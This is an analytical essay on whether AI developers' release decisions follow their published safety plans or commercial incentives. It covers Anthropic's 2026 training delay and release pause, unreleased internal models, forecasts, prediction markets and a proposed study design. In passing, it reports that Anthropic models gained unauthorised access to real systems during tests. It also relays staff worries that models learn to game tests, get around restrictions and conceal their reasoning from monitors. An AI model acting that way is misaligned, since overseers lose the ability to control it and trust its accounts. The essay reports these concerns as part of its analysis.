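- It had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if safety work fell short.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers got better at detecting misuse.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research was exempt.

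The release pause withholds a model from the public, the 14-day rule withholds one from Anthropic's own researchers, and the training delay postpones a model that doesn't exist yet. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay. He called the six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would give up about half of it.

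Anthropic's earlier plans partly predicted this. Its policies emphasise protecting model weights, and its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to prevent theft. The essay added a second purpose, alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. No published condition required a six-week delay or a 14-day rule, so the plan rule would at best have predicted the direction.

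Anthropic may have had several commercial motives. A stolen model could cost it billions, so better security protects revenue as well as the public. Amodei also asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that such rules favour firms that can afford large legal teams. The announcement could have been designed to win such a law. But Anthropic had to follow its own measures before any such law bound its competitors, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called the delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

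Government pressure was mostly against such restrictions. Trump had dismissed the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and his adviser David Sacks attacked Amodei for it. Anthropic had signed a safety agreement with the president, but Amodei's measures went further.

Fear of liability is a more plausible explanation, because a documented delay is useful evidence that a company took care. Anthropic's prospectus also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. But a company concerned mainly with lawsuits would want legal protection in exchange for following new rules. Amodei, as quoted by thezvi, argued instead that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability".

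### Did the delay cost anything?

If investors reward restraint, the incentive rule should predict more of it. Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 (15.9%) on 30 November to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that copy those indexes to buy. Tech Trenches notes that the shares had risen only about 7% in the morning, when the delay made headlines. More than half of the day's gain therefore came later, closer to when the funds had to buy.

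Investors had also known about most of the training delay since October, and the shares had been swinging widely. They traded below the $83 offering price before the market opened on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, and had recovered to about $92 by the Friday before the essay. The rise on 30 November shows that the announcement didn't cause a visible loss, but not how investors would have valued the company without the delay.

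Critics doubt that there was a delay at all. Freedom Bunker quotes one X user who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting that as moral restraint. Anthropic announced the original date only after abandoning it, so outsiders had no earlier public date against which to measure slippage. Tech Trenches adds that they won't see pre-training start either. The stated months are also imprecise, because a move "from November to January" could mean anything from 32 to 91 days.

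The release pause is easier to check, but it can't be checked yet. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days apart, so a forecaster who assumed the same gap again would not have expected another Fable before mid-January. Until then, outsiders can't distinguish a company that is observing its pause from one that has no model ready. The 14-day rule is harder to check because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and outsiders have no log of how it uses each new model. If models kept coming out 69 days apart, the rule would affect about a fifth of the time between them.

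Someone inside the company could check all three measures. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Evaluators with such access could also record planned training dates before they change. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so access alone won't satisfy a sceptic. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security work, which is a better sign of sincerity for now. Those employees would know if the transfers weren't real, and they can't work on new capabilities in the meantime.

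### Models that stay inside the company

In August, Anthropic's risk report described "Model 2", which was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks but which the company had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. This resembles SemiAnalysis's account of Claude 3.5 Opus. A developer can recover a model's cost by using it to improve other models, so commercial advantage explains the decision not to release Model 2 at least as well as caution does.

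On 24 November, Axios published a more alarming account, citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees thought the companies' unreleased models might be too powerful to deploy publicly, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. These models are far more capable than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

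Axios' sources worried that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game the tests and get around restrictions. Their other main worry was that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. One option was to offer the new abilities only through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first.

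OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company named a model, a condition or a date, so forecasters can't score either reply. Anthropic's point about internal models still matters because withholding a model from customers doesn't protect anyone from its misbehaviour in training. The break-ins of 2026 happened during training and testing, not because a customer misused a product.

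The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. Still, employees see test results long before anyone else. Six days after the article, Amodei announced the pause on general releases, which Anthropic must have been considering for some time. A forecaster who trusted the employees would have expected such a pause, even though the launches of September and November gave reason to expect releases to continue.

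### How long models wait before release

Outsiders rarely learn when a developer finishes training a model, so the available estimates start from different points.

| Model | Starting point | Release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Start of internal use | General, March 2023 | 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026, when Amodei says the hold began | Restricted, 7 April | 5 to 9 weeks |
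| Claude Fable 5 (same class as Mythos) | The same | General, 9 June | 14 to 18 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August, when OpenAI announced the slowdown | General, 3 September | 27 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 21 July, the reported start of pre-training | General, 13 October | 84 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | August, when it was already in heavy internal use | None planned | Undefined |

The figure for Argon is the most surprising because it includes training. FutureSearch's *Gemini 4 general availability date* gives 21 July as the start of pre-training, and Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* also describes the model as in pre-training that summer. If the date is right and Argon came from that run, Google completed pre-training, fine-tuning and safety testing in 12 weeks. The wait between the end of training and general release must then have been much shorter than GPT-4's six months.

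The wait was longer for Mythos than for Argon or Astra, but all three waits involved special restrictions and the developers chose which dates to disclose, so an average would mean little. A safer conclusion is that a developer can now get a finished model to the public within weeks if it wants to sell it, so a wait of several months needs an explanation.

Anthropic's training delay could become visible in the release date of its next model. If that model also took 84 days from the start of pre-training to general release, and pre-training started in January 2027, it would launch between 26 March and 25 April. An earlier release would cast doubt on the January start, but a later one would be harder to interpret because the pause on general releases could also have delayed it.

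## Forecasts by analysts, researchers and prediction markets

More than a year before journalists reported on Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models, two groups of forecasters disagreed about whether a leading developer would keep its best models for itself. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a developer does so. Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, which had co-written the scenario's timeline forecast, objected that commercial success might "trump the race to AGI".

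### OpenBrain's release decisions

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds Agent-1 mainly to speed up its own AI research and releases it in early 2026, after several public models catch up with its previous one. In late 2026 it releases a version that costs a tenth as much.

The scenario "AI 2027" describes a fictional developer, OpenBrain, that withholds its Agent-2 model in January 2027. OpenBrain cites the model's dangers, but its main motive is to concentrate on internal research. It releases a new model, Agent-3-mini, only in July 2027, after rivals launch models that approach the one it was using internally in January. It keeps the more capable Agent-3 inside the company.

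In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain behaves much as the stopping rule from the economic models suggests, waiting while its lead is safe and releasing when rivals get close. Its public reason for withholding Agent-2 would mislead anyone who believed it, so the scenario is not a forecast that developers will follow their published plans. The AI Futures Project and FutureSearch both expected developers to follow incentives, and their disagreement was mostly about which time horizon the incentive rule should use. The AI Futures Project emphasised a research lead that takes years to produce benefits, while FutureSearch emphasised revenue from customers.

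Schwarz and colleagues also expected slow experiments and government intervention to delay the scenario, and they thought intervention might be the most important factor. In the summer of 2026, the US government did restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### Reviews by both sides

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) looked at which developers were using AI to speed up their own research. It judged that only Anthropic focused heavily on this, through its programming tool Claude Code. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products with its video app Sora and shopping features, xAI and Meta were building AI companions, and Google hadn't changed course. FutureSearch called this "(light) evidence" for its view.

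The evidence was thin partly because outsiders can see a shopping feature but not an internal research programme. That same month, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an automated research intern, so it was pursuing both consumer products and research. FutureSearch also argued that a race led by Anthropic was less likely because the company's scaling policy would probably make it slow down at certain risk levels. Four months later, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause.

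The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a development the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. The estimate depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a higher mean (75%) and median (84%), partly because seven of them concerned computing. One objection, discussed on the blog Second Thoughts, was that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, while AI had sped up research by only 17% of the predicted amount.

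Two of the grades matter for releases. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey had underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. The lead among the top US companies was zero to two months, compared with the three to nine months the scenario had assumed.

OpenBrain's strategy of keeping models in-house would hurt a company with a small lead. If it were one month ahead and held a model back for six months, it would spend most of that time selling an inferior product. By the scenario's logic, a closer race should therefore bring earlier releases, and the AI Futures Project found that releases had become more frequent. It didn't grade the claim that a leading developer would focus on AI for research. Its comment on that passage covered how much AI helped with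 coding, but not how companies divided their chips or staff.

A reader of the grading guessed that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff. That guess was soon out of date. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, according to the AI Futures Project. Selected organisations got it 42 days later, and the public got a model of the same class after 105 days.

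By April, FutureSearch had become more sympathetic to the scenario. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the median forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI better, faster and cheaper than the best engineer at an AI company, from 2032 to 2031. It treated Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations as a match for the withholding of Agent-2 in the scenario. The resemblance is loose, because OpenBrain kept Agent-2 for research and told few people what it could do, while Anthropic publicly described Mythos Preview's hacking abilities and gave the model to outside defenders. FutureSearch also expected developers to withhold their best models increasingly often, although it still thought commercial distractions were real.

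In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase was methodological, because it had removed older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also clarified that its timeline forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they can't be used to predict whether a company will pause or a government will intervene. If Anthropic delays training, as it said in November it was doing, the assumption fails and the forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

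### Which predictions can be scored?

Most of the updates were to forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability. In April 2026, for example, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. A company that builds such a system could sell it the same month or never, so these forecasts don't show whether published plans or commercial incentives better predict releases.

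Developers started holding models back earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario, even though AI was improving more slowly. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain withholds its Agent-2 model 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that would take 28 months and happen in August 2027. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview after 12 months.

FutureSearch (2025) made commercial predictions that were more specific than its claim about priorities. It described how OpenAI's annual recurring revenue could grow from about $7 billion in early 2025 to $100 billion by mid-2027. The table separates predictions about capability, money, priorities and releases.

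| Source | Prediction | Type | Can outsiders score it? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The leading developer has $18 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | Money | Yes | OpenAI had about $20 billion |
| AI Futures Project | The leading developer reaches $55 billion in 2026 | Money | Yes | Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year |
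| AI Futures Project | Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind | Capability | Only with an agreed measure of the lead | 0 to 2 months, by the forecasters' own estimate in February |
| AI Futures Project | The leader withholds its best model in January 2027 | Release | Yes, if the company discloses the model | Not yet due |
| Schwarz and colleagues | Few developers will devote most of their resources to AI for their own use | Priorities | No, without a published breakdown | Unknown |
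| FutureSearch | OpenAI could reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027 | Money | Yes, but "could" gives no probability | Not yet due |
| FutureSearch | Developers will increasingly not release their best models | Release | Only with a count of unreleased models | Several examples, but no count |

Anthropic may reach $100 billion in annualized revenue before OpenAI does. To get there in the second quarter of 2027, Anthropic would have to increase its revenue by about 14% a quarter from the third quarter of 2026. If that happens, FutureSearch will have been right about how much a developer could earn but may have been wrong about which developer.

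The claim about resources would be hard to score even with access to a company's accounts, because a developer can sell a model and also use it for research. Two accountants could assign the training cost to different purposes and reach opposite conclusions about the company's priorities.

The events of 2026 fit parts of both forecasts. Developers launched models frequently, as expected if revenue mattered most. But Anthropic used a stronger model internally that it had no plans to sell, and OpenAI's researchers used AI agents heavily. Commercial success seems to have helped pay for the research race rather than taken priority over it. FutureSearch's emphasis on customers would have been the better guide to launches over the next few months, while *AI 2027* gave more warning that companies would end the year with much stronger models than the public could use.

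### What AI researchers expected

Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) were also divided on whether companies would sell AI that could speed up AI research. The study invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, nine were academics, and five came from industry and nonprofits.

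Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more nuanced answers, for instance that it would depend on the company. The paper also reports that 17 of all 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The two figures measure different things, since someone could expect companies to keep more of their best models to themselves but still sell weaker versions.

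| Why companies would keep the models | Interviews | Why companies would release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling them would help competitors | 12 | Companies need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing is worth more for research | 10 | Governments would intervene against secrecy | 7 |
| Others could copy or misuse them | 6 | Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | 6 |
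| | | Outside experts would find valuable uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

One participant illustrated the computing argument by suggesting that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that ratio, a company would sell access only if customers paid more than $1 million for the same computing. A startup founder replied, in effect, that holding a model back is expensive and companies can't wait for such returns when they need to raise billions of dollars every year.

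Most of these reasons are commercial. Concern about misuse comes closest to a published safety policy, but Field and colleagues group it with the fear that rivals will copy a model. The participants, like the two groups of forecasters, mainly disagreed about which incentive would matter more, so someone told only to "follow the incentives" could have taken either side.

The study is weak evidence of how common each view is. Only about one in seven invited researchers took part, and ten participants came through personal networks and recommendations. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the interviews into positions. Only one author developed the categories of reasons, so nobody measured whether a second person would have classified the reasons the same way.

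The interviewers asked about AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. Companies were selling such models in 2026, so the minority who expected public release were right about those, but the majority's view fits the strongest models better. Participants who expected governments to prevent secrecy were wrong at least in the case of GPT-5.6, because officials restricted access instead of widening it.

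### How a release-date market works

Prediction markets provide numerical estimates, whereas the forecasters and researchers mostly gave arguments. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if a developer releases a model by a given date and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 40 cents and a trader thinks the chance of release is 60%, buying it has an expected profit of 20 cents. Such purchases push the price up until traders no longer expect to gain, so the price is a rough estimate of the probability.

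Contracts with different deadlines can show when traders expect a launch. Suppose a contract for release by 30 June costs 35 cents, one for 31 July costs 60 cents, and one for 31 August costs 75 cents. The prices imply a 25% chance of release in July, 15% in August, and 25% later or never.

The percentage a prediction market displays can look more precise than it is. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, which was the midpoint between the buying and selling prices for "Yes." Buying "Yes" cost 68.3 cents, while buying "No" for 37.3 cents was equivalent to selling "Yes" for 62.7 cents.

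The gap between buying and selling prices matters more for unlikely outcomes. The site showed 7% for a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, but traders could buy "Yes" at 11.1 cents and sell it at only 3.2 cents. A trader who thought the true chance was 4% or 10% couldn't have profited by trading at those prices, so the price would have stayed the same.

Prices also reflect how much money traders have and how long they must wait to be paid. If they can earn 4% a year elsewhere, they won't pay more than about 96 cents for a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year. Traders who think a price is wrong may be unable or unwilling to bet enough to correct it. Winnings are smaller on company markets than on politics or sports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*, so traders may have less reason to research a launch.

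The wording of a prediction market contract is as important as its price. For example, a contract requiring general availability wouldn't have paid out when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### The GPT-5.2 trades

In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. The bets added to suspicions that people with private information from OpenAI and Google were trading on prediction markets.

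The winnings alone don't prove the traders were insiders. OpenAI had declared a "code red" over competition from Google's Gemini, so an outsider might also have expected a quick launch. With enough people betting, some will pick the right week by luck, and few journalists investigate losing accounts. The evidence would be stronger if a trader had repeatedly bet large sums shortly before unexpected launches and rarely lost.

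Gizmodo reports that a wider search by the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as likely to reflect inside knowledge of OpenAI, including bets on when the company would release GPT-5 and Sora. Thirteen accounts opened in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date, an average of almost $24,000 each. These bets are much harder to explain than four accounts winning a small bet.

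OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* relays a WIRED report that the company did not disclose the employee's name or trades, so outsiders can't connect the case with GPT-5.2 or any other release.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering over more than $1.2 million in Polymarket winnings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. It was the same prosecutors' second prediction-market case that year, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). The alleged bets were about Google's annual list of popular searches, not AI models, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the prosecutions may still discourage employees from trading in markets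 on model release dates. That would make the odds fairer for outsiders, but prices would reflect less of what employees know.

### How accurate are release-date markets?

No published study appears to have measured the accuracy of AI release-date markets at fixed times before their deadlines. Forecasters need this measurement because a price from the night before a launch is of little use to a customer planning months ahead. Suppose a contract trades at 30 cents one month before its deadline and 95 cents on the last evening, and the model comes out on time. The earlier price has a Brier score of 0.49 and the later one 0.0025. A platform that reported only final prices would make the market look almost perfect.

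Easy questions can also make a platform's average Brier score look better. A platform might have 100 contracts, 90 of them on launches that almost nobody expects. If it gives each of those 90 a 2% chance and none happens, each scores 0.0004. If it gives each of the other ten a 50% chance, each scores 0.25. The average is about 0.025, which looks excellent, although the platform did no better than a coin toss on the ten launches that were in doubt.

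A useful accuracy figure would therefore use prices from a stated time and include every contract the platform had open then. It would also show results by price, such as whether about 70% of contracts priced at 70 cents paid out. Even then, the results would be imprecise for some time. With 20 independent contracts priced at 70 cents, chance alone would typically shift the share that paid out by about 10 percentage points. Contracts on different deadlines for the same model aren't independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

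Insider trading makes the choice of date even more important. Employees may not know six months ahead when a model will be ready, but they may know almost exactly by the day before launch. If they trade mainly in the last two days, as the browser bets suggest, a market could be extremely accurate just before launch but no better than a published roadmap earlier on.

### Why an accurate price doesn't explain a decision

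A market can predict a launch date correctly without showing why the developer chose it. Suppose OpenAI had scheduled GPT-5.2 for 11 December months in advance and kept to its plan, or had intended to launch it in January but moved the date forward because of Gemini. In either case, an employee who had seen the final schedule would pay 90 cents for the contract, so the price gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

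Evidence about the motive has to come from other sources. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini's app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, and that monthly visits to ChatGPT fell in November for the second time in 2025. Those figures make it plausible that competition hurried the launch. An internal schedule from before the code red would be much stronger evidence, because it would show whether the launch date had moved.

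Price changes can reveal what traders believe about a developer's motives. If a contract on OpenAI's next model rises from 40 to 60 cents just after Google launches a rival, traders probably think that competition will bring OpenAI's release forward. They could be wrong, or an OpenAI employee might have started buying at the same time. It is just as ambiguous when a developer announces a date and the price doesn't change. Traders may not believe the announcement, or earlier bets by insiders may already have revealed the date.

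## How to test plans against incentives, and what can spoil the test

To compare how well published plans and commercial incentives predict releases, a researcher has to give information about each to a separate group of forecasters. A prediction market's price doesn't show which information helped, because traders can use a developer's announcements, its finances and leaks together. The forecasts also have to concern future decisions, because people asked now whether Anthropic would restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could already know the answer.

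### Setting up the test

The researcher could start with four fixed questions and ask them about each of five named developers on the first day of every quarter. Will the developer make a new flagship model available to everyone by the end of the quarter? Will it limit any new model to selected users? Will it let people download the weights of its best model? Will it publish safety test results for every new flagship on launch day? The researcher should ask on a fixed schedule because a list of announced launches would leave out developers that had announced nothing, and published plans help least in predicting what those developers will do.

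Each question needs a yes-or-no answer and an outside judge, as the State of AI Report shows. This annual review of the field publishes predictions and grades them itself a year later, without changing the wording. It counted two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits, three as misses and five as partly right. Its accuracy was therefore 20% if only full hits count and 45% if each partial hit counts as half. Over the years, it has been wrong more often about timing than direction, and has sometimes named the right trend but the wrong company. A test about named developers and deadlines will therefore probably make forecasters look worse than a test about general trends would.

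Next, the researcher saves a dated copy of every relevant policy, post and interview. Open Terms Archive already does part of this work. Its software checks 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day. The archive tracks written policies, so the researcher would still have to save the posts and interviews in which chief executives usually mention dates.

The plan group receives only developers' published plans. The incentive group receives only commercial facts, such as revenue, prices, funding, computing costs and rivals' launches, and a combined group receives both. The researcher needs to split documents that contain both intentions and accounts, such as a prospectus. Nobody can apply a promise to delay dangerous models without knowing how dangerous a model is, so all three groups should see the same published test results. If a promise depends on what rivals do, the researcher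 can tell the plan group whether the condition holds without giving the commercial details.

Forecasters should be assigned to groups at random, since the best ones might all pick the same group if they could choose. Forecasters will also remember things that aren't in their packet, such as the fact that OpenAI competes with Google. This outside knowledge makes the groups more alike and hides some of the real difference in how well plans and incentives predict releases. Recruiting people who don't follow the industry would help, though they may be worse at reading a safety policy.

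Prizes can distort forecasts too. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes football prediction tournaments in his university department. When he was leading near the end of one, he tried to protect his lead by switching to more cautious probabilities than he believed. Forecasters just behind the leader are tempted to exaggerate instead and hope for luck. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance, avoiding winner-takes-all prizes, and making any payment proportional to accuracy.

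A baseline shows whether the groups' forecasts are useful. It ignores plans and incentives and predicts each developer's next launch from the gaps between its past ones. Suppose a developer's last eight gaps between flagship launches were 40, 50, 57, 60, 69, 75, 80 and 90 days, and 45 days have passed since its latest launch. Seven of those gaps were longer than 45 days, and five of the seven ended by day 75. The baseline therefore gives a 71% chance of a launch in the next 30 days.

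The researcher then calculates Brier scores for the baseline and the three groups. If forecasters can update their answers, the score should cover the whole period. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), for example, averaged each forecaster's score over every day a question was open. Suppose a forecaster gives a launch a 30% chance for 50 days and a 90% chance for the last ten, and the model comes out on the final day. The last forecast scores an excellent 0.01, but the daily average is 0.41.

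The most useful comparison is between the combined group and the incentive group. If the combined group does better, the plans contained information that the commercial facts lacked. If the two groups do equally well, the plans added nothing, even if the plan group was accurate by itself. Comparing the combined group with the plan group shows whether incentives add anything to plans. If no group beats the baseline, neither the plans nor the commercial facts improved the forecasts.

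### A hazard model of release dates

Quarterly questions ignore whether a launch came on the first day of the quarter or the last. A hazard model uses the exact date. The hazard is the chance that a developer releases a model today, given that it hasn't released it yet. A simple version is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × *a*^*P* × *b*^*R*

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the daily chance of a release implied by the developer's usual rhythm. *P* is 1 on days within a week of the planned date and 0 otherwise. *R* is 1 if a rival has launched a comparable model in the past two weeks and 0 otherwise. The researcher estimates the multipliers *a* and *b* from past releases.

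Suppose the usual chance of a release is 1% a day, a nearby planned date multiplies that chance by 4, and a recent rival launch multiplies it by 1.5. The figures in the last column hold only if conditions stay the same for two weeks.

| Planned date nearby | Recent rival launch | Daily chance of release | Chance of release within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1% | 13% |
| No | Yes | 1.5% | 19% |
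| Yes | No | 4% | 44% |
| Yes | Yes | 6% | 58% |

To test whether plans improve predictions, the researcher fits the model with commercial inputs alone and then again with the planned date added. Suppose a nearby planned date multiplies the hazard by 4 when it is the only input, but by 1.2 once the model also includes rival launches, prices and the end of the financial quarter. The commercial inputs then already contained most of the plan's information. If the multiplier stayed close to 4, the plan added information that those inputs lacked. Adding an input never worsens the model's fit to past releases, so the researcher compares how well the two versions forecast later ones.

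Hazard models can also use launches that haven't happened, which an average of slippage has to leave out. On 7 August 2025, Elon Musk promised Grok 5, and xAI still hadn't released it on 10 November 2026. Each of those 460 days counts as evidence of a low hazard. But the precision of the estimates depends mainly on the number of launches, not the number of days. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per input, so 29 frontier releases could support two or three inputs.

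Each day's inputs must contain only what outsiders knew that day. A developer trying to preempt a rival launches first, so the model also needs an input for credible news of a rival's coming launch, such as OpenAI's posts about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

Minor updates and new flagships probably need separate forecasting models. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) presents a theory in which a company chooses between cheap, reversible "patches" and expensive "pivots", such as a new base model. The company also controls how often it publishes test results and technical notes, and it goes quiet just before a major release. If real developers do the same, a drop in their technical publications could help predict launches without relying on promises or financial data. This prediction is only theoretical, however, and the company in the theory publicly announces its quiet periods, which real developers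 rarely do.

The closest precedent for such a study is *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, in which Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan surveyed managers about 113 hardware, software and telecommunications products that their companies had announced in advance. About 70% were late, by an average of 9.3 weeks. Delays were longer for innovative products and for those announced to counter a competitor. They were shorter where departments worked well together and senior managers insisted on punctuality. Weaker evidence suggested that delays were also shorter where the company dominated its market or had partners powerful enough to punish it.

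This suggests that a model for predicting AI releases should include a developer's ability to finish on time as well as its plans and incentives. Outsiders will find that ability hard to measure. Cooperation between departments had the clearest effect in the survey, but only insiders could rate it. They also rated it after learning whether their product was late, which may have made the link between cooperation and timeliness look stronger than it was.

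### How many releases the test needs

A small gap between two groups' average scores could easily be luck. The researcher can remove some of the noise by subtracting one group's Brier score from the other's for each release and averaging the differences, since an unexpected launch usually worsens both groups' scores. If the differences have a standard deviation of *s*, their average over *n* independent releases has a standard error of *s*/√*n*.

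Suppose two groups' mean Brier scores differ by 0.04 and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. For the gap to reach two standard errors,

0.04 = 2 × 0.25/√*n*, so √*n* = 12.5 and *n* ≈ 156.

A standard deviation of 0.25 means the groups disagree quite strongly. MacKay shows that luck alone can't make the standard deviation larger than the typical distance between the two forecasts, so the groups would usually be about 25 percentage points apart. If one group forecasts 45% and the other 70%, the higher forecast scores 0.21 better when the launch happens and 0.29 worse when it doesn't.

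Even 156 releases would often be too few. If the true gap is 0.04, chance will push the measured gap below 0.04 about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number needed to detect a real difference with a given probability. Here, an 80% chance of detection, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 307 releases. If five developers each made eight major releases a year, collecting 156 would take almost four years and 307 almost eight.

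Those figures also hold only if releases are independent, and they often aren't. If the three rivals that launched just before Astra in September 2026 were reacting to it, a forecaster who predicted Astra's date could have got all four dates right for the same reason. The researcher should treat linked launches as a group and calculate the standard error from differences between groups. A permutation test can help show which developers' release dates are linked. When Miller made this kind of correction for sets of related test questions, the standard error became up to three times as large. If it doubled for AI releases, the test would need 625 releases instead of 156.

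*AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses a bootstrap to check whether a gap between two groups could be due to luck. The researcher subtracts the average gap from every paired difference, so that neither group is ahead overall, then draws 10,000 random samples from the results. If few samples have a gap as large as the real one, luck is a poor explanation. When launches are linked, the researcher should draw them together as a group.

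The test needs far fewer decisions if the two groups' forecasts differ widely. Suppose the plan group says 75%, the incentive group says 25%, and the true chance is 75%. The expected gap in their scores is 0.25 per decision, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the expected gap would equal two standard errors after 12 independent decisions of this kind. The researcher should look for questions on which the groups disagree, but select them before the outcomes are known. Outsiders learned of only about half a dozen clear decisions to withhold or delay a model in 2026, so collecting even 12 could take a couple of years.

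### Plans that already reflect incentives

Managers know about their rivals and investors when they write plans. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements after a rival releases a dangerous model. If OpenAI did so, both the plan and the incentive would have allowed for the decision, and a good score for the plan group would partly reflect commercial facts.

Surprises that come after a developer publishes a plan are the best way to separate the influence of plans from that of incentives. For example, OpenAI's statements from before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 couldn't have allowed for the reaction to it. A researcher could collect such surprises and check whether developers kept their announced dates. Plans have an influence of their own if developers usually did, but incentives are stronger if they usually released sooner, as Altman said OpenAI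 would after R1.

Technical readiness can also make a plan seem to have caused a launch when it didn't. When a model is nearly finished, its developer has a reason to announce a date and is also likely to launch soon. OpenAI announced GPT-4.5 15 days before releasing it, presumably because the model was almost ready. The announcement may have had no effect on the launch, though customers could still rely on it.

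To test whether announcing a date affects a model's release, a researcher would compare models at the same stage of development, some with announced dates and some without. The stage is hard to judge from outside. For example, Google's employees were using Gemini 3.5 Pro, but the public never got it.

Regulation can affect several companies' plans at once. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's, which could mean that Anthropic influenced its rivals. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that all three may have been responding to similar regulatory pressure. Comparing the safeguards developers adopted before a law was expected with those they adopted afterwards would help separate these explanations, though three companies are a very small sample.

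### Incentives loose enough to explain anything

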